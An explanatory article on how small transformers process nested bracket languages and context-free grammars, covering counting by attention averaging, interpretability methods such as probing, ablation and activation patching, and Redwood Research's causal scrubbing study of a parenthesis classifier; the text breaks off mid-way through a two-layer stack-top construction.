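# How transformers track nested brackets and context-free structure

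## Bracket languages, grammars and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and, in most uses, into a prediction of the next symbol. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The text they process is nested, with clauses inside clauses and, in program code, brackets inside brackets. How a large model keeps track of this nesting is hard to find out, partly because nobody can write down the correct computation for ordinary English. Researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial languages, mostly strings of balanced brackets and strings from invented grammars. In these languages, a short definition determines the right answer at every position, and computer scientists have had good algorithms for finding it since the 1960s. Researchers can then check whether anything inside the trained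 network resembles those algorithms.

### Bracket strings and the stack

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-k has k types of bracket. A string belongs to Dyck-k if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a Dyck-k string, the closing bracket of the same type, and another Dyck-k string. For example, [ ( ) ] belongs to Dyck-2 but [ ( ] ) does not, although both contain the same four brackets.

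The usual way to check a string is with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. Each opening bracket goes onto the end of the list. Each closing bracket removes the last item, which must be of the same type, and the list must be empty when the string ends. The depth at any point is the size of the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The stack top is the most recent opening bracket not yet closed, and it determines which closing bracket may come next. For the Dyck-3 string [ { } ] the procedure runs as follows.

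| Position | Token | Stack afterwards | Depth | Stack top | Closing bracket that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | ( | 1 | ( | ) |
| 2 | ) | empty | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | [ | [ | 1 | [ | ] |
| 4 | { | [ { | 2 | { | } |
| 5 | } | [ | 1 | [ | ] |
| 6 | ] | empty | 0 | none | none |

Depth is 1 after positions 1, 3 and 5, but the closing bracket that may come next is round after position 1 and square after positions 3 and 5. Tracking depth is enough when there is only one type of bracket, but with several types a network must also identify the bracket on top of the stack, which may be far back. At position 5, a completed pair already separates that bracket from the current end of the string, and this gap can be any length.

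Many experiments limit how deeply brackets can nest. The bounded language Dyck-(k, D) contains only the Dyck-k strings in which at most D brackets are ever open at once. One reason is to match natural language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep, as Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. Another is that theorists have proved limits on what transformers can do with unbounded nesting.

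The depth bound makes Dyck-(k, D) a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognise it. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) concludes that the interesting question is therefore how little memory the task requires. The number of possible stacks is 1 + k + k² + … + k^D. This is about 10.8 trillion for Dyck-(20, 10), the language on which Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) train their basic models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. No small network can hold a table of that size, but 44 bits are enough to encode any one of those stacks, so a network that does well on this language has presumably found some compact scheme.

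### Context-free grammars

Brackets are the simplest case of a wider class. A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules, each rewriting one symbol as a sequence of symbols, applied until only words or characters remain. The symbols that stand for whole phrases and do not appear in the finished string are nonterminals, and one of them, usually S, is the starting point. Here is a grammar with four rules and one nonterminal:

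```
S → a S a
S → b S b
S → a a
S → b b
```

It generates the even-length strings that read the same in both directions, such as a b b a. A parse tree records which rule produced which part of a string. The string a a a a has exactly one:

```
     S
   / | \
  a  S  a
    / \
   a   a
```

A span is a stretch of consecutive tokens that one nonterminal may have produced. In a a a a, three spans of length two (the first pair, the middle pair and the last pair) fit the rule S → a a, but only the middle pair occurs in the tree. The string is locally ambiguous, meaning that part of it has a possible analysis that the whole rules out. A greedy parser, which commits to a combination as soon as it finds one, fails on this string. Working from the left, it turns the first two characters into S, then the last two, and is left with S S, which no rule can join. Looking a few characters ahead would not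 help, because the correct pair is always in the exact middle, and the middle depends on where the string ends.

Brackets never cause this problem. Each token's shape shows whether it opens or closes, and a closing bracket can only match the opening bracket on top of the stack. Later tokens can't change that match, so a single pass with a fixed amount of work per token is enough.

Adding a fifth rule, S → S S, makes the grammar fully ambiguous. Now a a a a has two complete trees, the one above and one with two pairs side by side. The greedy parser would find the second and miss the first. Finding one tree may be enough to decide whether the string is grammatical, but a model that must assign probabilities needs both, since both contribute. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem formally. When a nonterminal produces a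 long span by a rule with two symbols on the right, the span splits into two shorter ones at a point that isn't given in advance, so the parser has to consider every candidate. The standard algorithms do this by dynamic programming, storing the answers for short spans and combining them into answers for longer ones, in time that grows with the cube of the string's length.

In 1959, Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published a theorem that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language in two steps. The first step keeps only the bracket strings that also belong to some regular language, and the second replaces each bracket with a fixed string of characters, which may be empty. For example, the language of the four-rule grammar above can be obtained from Dyck-2 with round and square brackets. The first step keeps the non-empty strings in which every opening bracket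 precedes every closing one, and the second replaces each round bracket with a and each square bracket with b, so ( [ ] ) becomes a b b a.

This is why Yao and colleagues write that Dyck-k "contains the essence of all context-free languages", and why results about brackets matter outside the study of brackets. But once the replacement step has turned both ( and ) into a, the string no longer shows which characters open and which close, and recovering that information is why parsing takes so much computation. Experiments on Dyck languages therefore test how a network handles nesting that is explicitly marked. To study how it searches for hidden nesting, researchers need grammars with local ambiguity.

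### Three training tasks

Most of the bracket studies use next-token prediction, in which the network receives a prefix and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The exact target depends on how the experimenters generate their strings. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the next bracket is an opening bracket with probability q, with all k types equally likely, and otherwise it is the one legal closing bracket. It must open at depth 0 and close at the maximum depth D. With three types, q = 1/2 and room for more nesting, the right output after [ { is 1/6 for each opening bracket, 1/2 for } and zero for the other two closing brackets. No model can predict whether the random process will open or close a bracket, so the useful test is whether it picks the right type of closing bracket. Theorists use a stricter criterion. Yao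 and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some positive threshold, the strings whose every token receives at least that probability are exactly the strings of the language.

In masked-token prediction, the network predicts tokens hidden anywhere in a string, using the context on both sides. In [ ? } ], the hidden token must be {, which the left-hand context alone would not determine. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this task with strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar (CFG), in which each rule has a probability of being used.

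The remaining task is classification, in which the network reads a whole string and classifies it as balanced or not. In the usual set-up, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a linear map reduces the vector at the last position to one number, and a positive number means "accept". This gives the network only one yes-or-no label per string to learn from, which is little guidance when one wrong bracket anywhere changes the answer. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) describes experiments that add further objectives on the valid strings. In one of these, the network predicts at every position whether each symbol could legally come next. These extra labels carry information about strings that are not in the training set.

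To predict the next token, a model needs to know the current top of the stack, while to classify a string, it needs to know whether any error has occurred so far. For Dyck-1, the depth at each position is enough to tell. A mechanism that a study finds under one objective may therefore be missing under another.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into a vector and, in most designs, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each position to which every layer adds its output. A quantity that an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

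Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At each position an attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores at position i into positive weights that sum to one:

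weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

The head's output at i is the weighted average of all the values, using these weights. The full table of weights is called the attention pattern. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

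An attention head averages over all the positions it can attend to if their scores are equal, and reads almost entirely from one position if that position's score is far above the rest. If one of five positions scores 5 points above four tied others, it receives about 97% of the weight. With the same lead among 500 positions, it receives only about 23%, which is one reason a network that retrieves brackets well in short strings can do worse in long ones. A head has stack-like attention if it puts nearly all its weight on the stack top. In [ { } ], such a head at position 5 would read from position 3.

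A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, sets negative entries to zero (or applies a smoother function with a similar effect), and applies a second linear map. An MLP can convert a retrieved [ into a high score for ], or test whether a number is above a threshold, but it cannot fetch information from other positions in the string.

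Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. Designers added it to stabilise training. It also affects what a network can compute, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences, and Yang and colleagues give constructions that depend on this magnification. After the last layer, a linear map and another softmax turn each position's vector into probabilities for the tokens.

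### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a quantity such as depth from a network's internal vectors. If a linear probe succeeds on strings it has not seen, the vectors hold the quantity in a form that a linear map can extract. But depth is a difference of two counts, so, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out, a probe can easily read it from any vectors that hold running counts of the tokens. A quantity may also be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it. Causal claims require methods that intervene on the network. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% used such methods.

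Ablation is the bluntest intervention. Experimenters remove a component, a direction or an attention link and measure how the output changes. They may overwrite a head's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, or subtract from each vector its component along the direction a probe has found. A large drop in accuracy shows that the network, as it stands, is sensitive to that change. Jiang gives a small counterexample to stronger conclusions. Suppose a network stores a quantity y twice, in the vector (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). Accuracy collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. In both cases y is still there and a new probe will find it, so neither outcome settles whether the network needs y.

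Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a network into another to test whether it restores the first run's answer. For example, the legal closing bracket is `]` after the prefix `[ { }` and `)` after `( { }`. If copying the residual-stream vector at the last position from the first run into the second switches the network's prediction from `)` to `]`, the vector is sufficient in this context to carry the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Patching after the final layer must produce this switch, because the prediction depends only on that vector, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which the patch works. This pair of prefixes can't show how the network represents depth, which is the same at every position in both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only what differs between the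 two inputs.

They also distinguish the two directions of copying. Copying a vector from the run with the right answer into the corrupted run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted vector into the good run tests whether the answer depends on it. If two heads each fetch the opening bracket and either is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting one has no effect. If the network needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting either breaks the output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses the redundant case in an idealised model and finds that different quantities govern the effects of patching and of ablation, so without further assumptions neither result bounds the other.

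All such interventions can also create vectors that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc of radius r. If the natural vectors fill the disc, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Sometimes the deviation has no effect on later layers. In worse cases it activates pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, and these may even produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see.

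In practice, a claimed circuit should be supported by several kinds of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, replacing the circuit with something simpler preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

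## Counting open brackets by averaging

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes, so it can count open brackets by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. A transformer has no such running memory, but its attention heads can average over the whole prefix. If each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, this average is the number of open brackets divided by the length of the prefix.

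### Depth divided by position

Take an attention head with a causal mask and a key matrix full of zeros. All its scores are zero, so each of the first t tokens gets a weight of 1/t. Let the head's value be +1 for any opening bracket and −1 for any closing bracket. At position t the head then outputs

(opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far) / t = depth / t.

For the string `( ) [ { } ]` the outputs are as follows.

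| Position | Token | Depth | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | `]` | 0 | 0 |

Depth 1 gives an output of 1 at position 1, 1/3 at position 3 and 1/5 at position 5. Different depths can also give the same output. After a string of only opening brackets, the output is always 1, because depth equals position. In long strings, the outputs for different depths are close together. For example, at position 100, depths of 2 and 4 give 0.02 and 0.04.

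Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the output is zero exactly when the brackets so far balance, and negative exactly when there have been too many closing brackets. That is enough for Dyck-1, but a network that has to enforce a maximum depth, or compare the depths at two different positions, must undo the division.

One way to recover the depth is to compute a second average with the same denominator. A start token is placed before the string, and the head also averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. At position t of the string, the two outputs are depth/(t + 1) and 1/(t + 1), and their ratio is the depth. Layer normalisation can cancel the shared denominator. In the simplest case, the vector holds only these two numbers and their negatives. The four entries average zero, so dividing them by their standard deviation removes the factor of t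 + 1. Depth 1 becomes (1, −1, 1, −1) at every position, and depth 2 becomes roughly (1.26, −1.26, 0.63, −0.63). Yao and colleagues use layer normalisation and the residual connection for this purpose in the first layer of their hand-built network for bounded Dyck languages. Alternatively, an MLP that receives both the average and an encoding of the position can learn to map averages to depths at each position. That would be closer to a lookup table, and there is no reason to expect it to work at positions that never occurred in training.

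Trained networks do something similar. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(20, 10) and found that the first layer attended broadly and computed the depth at each position. Researchers have also described a model trained on program code that uses averaging to count depth in nested lists.

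### Networks trained to count

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, proposed the averaging construction and looked for it in trained networks. They worked mainly with Shuffle-Dyck, a family of languages that can be recognized with several counters and no stack. A string belongs to Shuffle-k if each of its k bracket types balances when the other types are ignored. The types may cross, so `( [ ) ]` is in Shuffle-2 although it is not in Dyck-2. Shuffle-1 is the same as Dyck-1.

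Their construction gives each bracket type two coordinates. An opening bracket of that type sets them to +1 and −1, a closing bracket sets them to −1 and +1, and other types set both to zero. After uniform averaging, the first coordinate is that type's depth divided by the position, and the second is the negative of the first. The MLP then sets negative entries to zero, so the first coordinate is positive if brackets of that type are still open, and the second is positive if too many have closed. A string is valid if the second coordinate for every type stays at zero throughout and all coordinates are zero at the end.

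This leaves the errors scattered over the positions where they occurred, but a classifier has to combine them at one position. Yang and colleagues write out this step for Dyck-1. The MLP in the first layer produces an error signal wherever the running balance is negative, and a head in the second layer averages these signals, so the vector at the last position shows both whether the string ended in balance and whether the balance was ever negative. In exact arithmetic, the same weights work for strings of any length. With limited precision, the averages eventually become too small to tell apart, but Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the length at which this happens grows exponentially with the number of bits.

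In the experiments, the networks had to predict at every position which symbols could legally come next. A test string counted as correct only if the full set of predicted symbols was right at every position, which is much stricter than averaging over positions. For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2, the networks were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 brackets and tested on strings of up to 150. The researchers compared three ways of giving the network information about order: adding a vector for each absolute position, encoding the relative distance between positions, and adding nothing, so that only the causal mask distinguished earlier tokens from later ones.

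On Dyck-1, transformers with the mask alone and those with absolute encodings got every test string right at all lengths. On the Shuffle languages, all the designs were perfect at the shortest lengths, but their results differed on the longest test strings. The table gives the percentage of these longest strings that each design got entirely right, averaged over its five best training configurations. It includes the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, for comparison.

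| Language | Mask only | Absolute encodings | Relative encodings | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | 93.0 | 63.3 | 3.8 | 100.0 |
| Shuffle-4 | 98.8 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 99.6 |
| Shuffle-6 | 94.0 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 99.5 |

So the design with the least information about position generalised best. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the other networks did worse because testing involved position encodings that were absent from training. The averaging construction fits this explanation, since the task requires only the sign of the average, which can be computed without position encodings.

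To check whether the networks were averaging, the researchers examined the single attention layer of the smallest network that generalised well on Shuffle-2. Its attention weights were nearly uniform. The value vectors for opening and closing brackets of the same type had opposite signs and similar sizes. Different coordinates of the layer's output tracked the ratio of depth to position for the two bracket types, with a correlation of about 0.99.

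They found the same pattern in a network trained on Boolean expressions in prefix notation, where the operator comes before its arguments. Here the network has to track how many arguments are still missing. An operator with r arguments supplies one missing argument and requires r more, so the construction gives it the value r − 1. In the trained network, an operator with three arguments had a value almost three times that of an operator with one, which fits values of r instead. The difference is probably harmless, because adding the same constant to every token's value only shifts the average by that constant.

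This evidence is all correlational, and it comes from a few small networks that the researchers picked because they worked well. A correlation of 0.99 between a layer's output and depth/t is hard to explain if the layer does something unrelated, especially when the weights also have the right form. But the researchers did not change the average and check that the predictions changed with it. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) and *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) later studied the same languages, the first with depth probes and the second with interventions.

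### Where plain averaging fails

The mechanism fails on two small variations of Dyck-1. The first adds a reset symbol, `#`, which cancels everything before it, so only the brackets after it must balance. For example, `) ( # ( )` is valid and `# ) ( ( )` isn't, though both contain the same five tokens and end with the same one. A single attention layer without position encodings produces the same output at the end of both strings, because it computes a weighted average in which each weight depends only on the current token and the token being attended to. A second layer solves the problem because its keys and values can depend on what came before each token. With the mask but no position encodings, one-layer networks got 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths, while two-layer networks got 100% right at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings.

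The other change is a depth limit. In Dyck-(1, 2), the prefix `(` may continue with another opening bracket but `( (` may not. A network with no position encodings and no start token produces the same output after both prefixes. Their tokens are all the same, so every average over them is the same vector at every layer. The networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues that relied on the mask alone got 7.8% of Dyck-(1, 2) strings right at the training lengths. Networks with position encodings got 74.6% right at those lengths but only 3.1% on longer strings, while LSTMs scored 100% on both.

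The depth limit turns Dyck-1 into a regular language, which is simpler by the usual classification but harder for an averaging network, because the network needs the depth itself and not just its sign. A start token would remove the impossibility, since its share of the average shrinks as the string grows. Friedman and colleagues later got perfect accuracy on new Dyck-(20, 10) strings like those in training, using two layers and learned position encodings. But they scored only the type of closing bracket, which a network can choose correctly without detecting that the depth limit has been reached.

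### A classifier that counts from the right

The most detailed account of a counting network comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose researchers analysed a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) used this account as a test case for a new method of checking such explanations.

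The network has three layers with two attention heads each and no causal mask. A begin token occupies position 0, the brackets start at position 1, and the network classifies the string from the vector at position 0. It was trained on 100,000 labelled strings, most of them random, with some special cases and some strings that other models had misclassified. The analysis uses only the random strings, about 26% of which are balanced. The network classifies 99.99% of the random strings correctly.

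Since the verdict comes from the left end, it is natural for the network to count from the right. For each position i, take the suffix that runs from i to the end of the string, and let p be the share of its brackets that are opening brackets. A string is balanced if two conditions hold:

- p is exactly 1/2 for the whole string, so there are as many opening as closing brackets (the count test);
- p is at most 1/2 for every suffix, so no opening bracket is left without a closing bracket to its right (the suffix test).

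The quantity 2p − 1 equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the length of the suffix, so this is the same ratio as before, read in the other direction. Here is the calculation for `( ) ) (`.

| Position | Suffix | p | 2p − 1 | Suffix test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `( ) ) (` | 1/2 | 0 | pass |
| 2 | `) ) (` | 1/3 | −1/3 | pass |
| 3 | `) (` | 1/2 | 0 | pass |
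| 4 | `(` | 1 | 1 | fail |

The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so it passes the count test. It fails the suffix test at position 4, where an opening bracket has nothing after it. Counting from the left would also find a fault, at position 3, where the depth falls to −1.

According to Redwood's explanation, one head does the averaging for both tests. This is head 0.0, where the digits give the layer and the head, both numbered from zero. At each position it attends roughly equally to that position and all later ones. Call the vector that it writes for an opening bracket h_open and the vector for a closing bracket h_close. With perfectly even attention over the suffix, its output would be

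p · h_open + (1 − p) · h_close = (h_open + h_close)/2 + (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2.

The first term on the right is the same for every string. It is also small, because h_open and h_close point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. Dropping it leaves Redwood's approximation,

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2,

which places the share of opening brackets along a single direction in the residual stream. The vectors barely depend on where in the string a bracket stands. One complication is that the attention is independent of bracket type only when the position doing the reading holds an opening bracket. For the suffix test this costs nothing. Going from right to left, p can rise above 1/2 for the first time only at an opening bracket, so those are the positions where an accurate value is needed.

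The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn these shares into yes-or-no features. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test to position 0 from position 1, where the suffix is the whole string. Head 2.1 gathers the results of the suffix test from all positions, attending mainly to positions where the test fails. For `( ) ) (`, the explanation predicts that heads 1.0 and 2.0 contribute evidence for "balanced", but that head 2.1's evidence against it decides the verdict.

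Like the networks trained on Shuffle-Dyck, this network doesn't need to compute the depth. It only checks the sign of p − 1/2, so the length of the suffix doesn't matter.

The researchers measured how heads 2.0 and 2.1 affected the verdict on random strings, and most of the results matched their expectations. But head 2.0 also contributed negatively for about half of the strings that failed only the suffix test, a failure it wasn't expected to detect. The researchers needed a way to measure how much such discrepancies mattered.

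### Testing an explanation by swapping

Causal scrubbing applies activation patching to a whole explanation at once. The researchers first state the explanation as a diagram that specifies which parts of the network matter and which feature of the input each part computes. The diagram implies that replacing many of the parts' outputs with outputs from other strings should be harmless. If a head computes only whether the counts are equal, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string that gives the same answer. An irrelevant part's output can come from any string. The algorithm makes all the replacements that the diagram permits, choosing the substitute strings at random and working backwards from the network's output towards its input, and then measures how well the altered network performs.

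Suppose the string to be classified is `( ) ) (`, and the explanation covers only the three late heads. The algorithm draws a random string that passes the count test, perhaps `( ( ) )`, and uses it to compute the output of head 1.0. It draws another such string for head 2.0. For head 2.1, it draws a string that fails the suffix test, perhaps `( ( ( )`. All other contributions to the final vector come from one more string, drawn without any condition. The network never runs on `( ) ) (` itself, but if the explanation is right, the network should still output "unbalanced".

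Chan and colleagues prefer these substitutes to the zeros or averages of ordinary ablation because they claim only that a component's output carries no relevant information beyond the named feature, not that the network would work without the component. An output from another string keeps the usual range and variability and breaks only the link to the current input. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network that normally uses module M2 but, because it was trained with random components switched off, has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero triggers this fallback, so the network still performs well and M2 looks irrelevant. Substituting M2's output from a different input causes errors, which reveal that the network depends on M2.

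The score is the percentage of cross-entropy loss recovered. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. The unaltered network's loss of 0.0003 counts as 100%. Shuffling its outputs among the strings, so that they are unrelated to the right answers, gives a loss of 4.30, which counts as 0%.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test equal counts; head 2.1 applies the suffix test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
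| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also test for an opening first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the count coming from head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, with only φ(p) carrying the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Suffix test broken down position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected share of opening brackets | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Count through φ(p) and corrected suffix test together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

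The improvement from 88% to 93% came from strings such as `) ( ( )`, which have equal counts but start with a closing bracket. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat them as unbalanced. The simpler explanation allowed the algorithm to substitute these strings for balanced ones, which pushed the network towards the wrong answer. With the first bracket included in the test, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. But the researchers acknowledge that 88% alone would not have alerted them to the mistake. Equal counts and the true feature agree on most strings, and an explanation that uses a feature so similar to the true one scores only slightly lower.

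The next two rows are more specific about where the count comes from, and the score drops by about five points. Replacing everything in head 0.0's output except φ(p) with material from unrelated strings did not lower the score further, which supports the claim that the count lies along one direction. This support is weaker than the 88% score suggests, because the score was still 84% when the researchers replaced all of head 0.0's output along these paths with its output on a random string. All of the specific claims about how head 0.0 supplies the count therefore account for only the four-point difference.

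### The suffix test

The suffix test proved harder to explain. To check it, the algorithm replaced the input to head 2.1 separately at each position, using a string that gave the same test result at that position. A balanced string could receive up to 40 independent substitutes. Since head 2.1 responds to a single failure anywhere, one substitute containing some evidence of imbalance could change the classification to "unbalanced". The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, and the score fell to 77%.

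Part of the problem was the assumption that head 0.0 attends only to the suffix. In fact it gives some weight, b, to the brackets before position i, so it computes something closer to

b × (share in the prefix) + (1 − b) × (share in the suffix).

This blurred quantity still gives the right answer on every string that passes the count test. In such a string, the overall share of opening brackets is 1/2, so if the suffix has a share above 1/2, the prefix must have a share below it. Even attention over the string would average the two shares to exactly 1/2. Head 0.0 gives the prefix less weight than that, so the average moves from 1/2 towards the suffix's share. In `( ) ) (`, the prefix before position 4 has a share of 1/3 and the suffix has a share of 1. Even attention would put 3/4 of the weight on the prefix and yield 1/2. If the head put only 0.3 there, the result would be 0.8, which is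 above 1/2 and so still reveals the failure.

The blurred version can miss a suffix failure in strings that fail the count test, such as a string of mostly closing brackets with one opening bracket at the end. The network can still reject these strings because heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect the unequal counts. Using the blurred share in the explanation raised the score from 77% to 84%.

The researchers also reached 84% another way, but concluded that this improvement was not legitimate. Starting from the 77% version, they made the explanation more specific by adding that only three parts of head 2.1's input mattered (the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLPs) and that each separately carried the result of the suffix test. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, which should normally lower the score, but here it rose by seven points. A variant that kept the three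 parts together and replaced only the rest of the input from a random string scored 81%.

The cause was the same stray evidence that had produced the 77%. Some strings pass the suffix test at a given position but still leave a signal for "unbalanced" there. The signal reaches head 2.1 at full strength when all of the head's input at that position comes from one such string, but mixing pieces from four different strings dilutes it, and the head often fails to respond. The additional swaps therefore hid an error in the explanation. If the three parts carry only the result of the suffix test, taking all of the input from a single string should be equally valid, but doing that gives 77% again.

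The appendix describes a more extreme case. A model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number, which it can't compute. On easy questions, a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard questions, a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Suppose someone falsely proposes that the model outputs the correct answer on hard questions. The proposal allows the algorithm to replace a hard question with an easy one on which the model guesses the required bit. The algorithm does this half the time, so the altered model averages 5 points on hard questions instead of 0.

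As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose letting an adversary add any restriction on the swaps that changes the score. An explanation passes only if no added restriction changes the score much. They had not worked out how to do this in general, because an adversary might divide the network's computation in a way that can't be combined with the original diagram.

### What 72% is worth

Combining the account of the count with the corrected suffix test gives a loss of 1.22, roughly the sum of the two separate losses. In a later comment the team pointed out an embarrassing comparison. A "model" that ignores its input and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of

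−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

By this measure, the network reduced to its explained parts does worse than a constant prediction. Both position-by-position versions of the suffix test also do worse, with losses of 0.97 and 0.68, and the versions that trace the count to head 0.0 do only slightly better than the constant. This is hard to see on the scale because its zero point is a loss of 4.30, which results from predictions that are extremely confident but unrelated to the truth.

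The team replied that the explanation is still meaningful. The network gives nearly all its answers with great confidence, and scrubbing preserves that confidence, so each answer that the swaps make wrong adds a lot to the loss. A constant guess avoids this penalty because it is never very confident. The team expected that a simple rescaling of the altered network's outputs, fitted to reduce its confidence, would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The altered network is also right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". This is some evidence that the explained parts help the network answer correctly, though 82% is far below 99.99%.

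The researchers later became less sure of the scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by their uses instead, such as whether they help people construct inputs that fool the network. Another test would be whether an explanation can distinguish between different mechanisms in the network. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described the main contribution of *Causal Scrubbing* as a set of negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up that line of research.

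## Finding the opening bracket that a closing bracket must match

If there is only one type of bracket, the network needs only the nesting depth to determine whether a closing bracket may come next. With several types, it must also retrieve the type of the most recent unclosed opening bracket, wherever that bracket is in the string, because the type can't be determined from depth.

Depth still helps the network find the stack top, which is the latest opening bracket that hasn't been closed. If each opening bracket counts towards its own depth, the stack top is the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. Suppose the stack top has depth d. Every bracket that opened after it has closed, so the current depth is also d. No later bracket can have opened at depth d, because the depth would first have had to fall to d − 1, which would have closed the stack top. In `( ) [ { }`,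 the opening brackets have depths 1, 1 and 2, and the current depth is 1, so the stack top is `[`, the later of the two brackets at depth 1.

Depth and the stack top together determine the set of tokens that can legally follow any prefix in Dyck-(k, D). *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) explains that a network that predicts all these sets correctly can also decide membership, because a string belongs to the language exactly when each of its tokens can legally follow the tokens before it.

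### A lookup in two layers

Yao and colleagues wrote out weights for a two-layer transformer that performs this lookup. The vector at position i initially contains a binary code for the bracket type, a bit o that is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones, the number i/n, where n is the maximum length, and two empty entries for the depth.

The first layer averages over the prefix and obtains depth/i, as in the counting networks. The second layer can't match on this number, partly because of the denominator. Even the plain depth would not work, because attention scores are dot products, and the product of two numbers isn't largest when they are equal. A query of 1 scores higher with a key of 2 than with a key of 1. The MLP therefore turns each depth d into a vector of length 1 that points at the angle

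θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

To do so, it forms the two numbers d/i and (D + 2 − d)/i, where an extra attention head or position entry supplies 1/i. Layer normalisation then cancels the shared denominator, as in the counting construction, and the ratio of the two numbers sets the vector's angle. For D = 2, depths 0, 1 and 2 become vectors at 0, 18 and 45 degrees.

Two depth vectors have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. The vectors in the original construction all lie within a quarter of a circle, although Friedman and colleagues describe them as orthogonal in their summary of it. With D = 10, the vectors for depths 0 and 1 have a dot product of 0.996. Orthogonal vectors would need a dimension for each depth. These need only two for any D, but the second layer must magnify small differences.

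If v_i is the depth vector at position i, the second layer's score between positions i and j is

20D² (v_i · v_j) + j/n + 2o_j.

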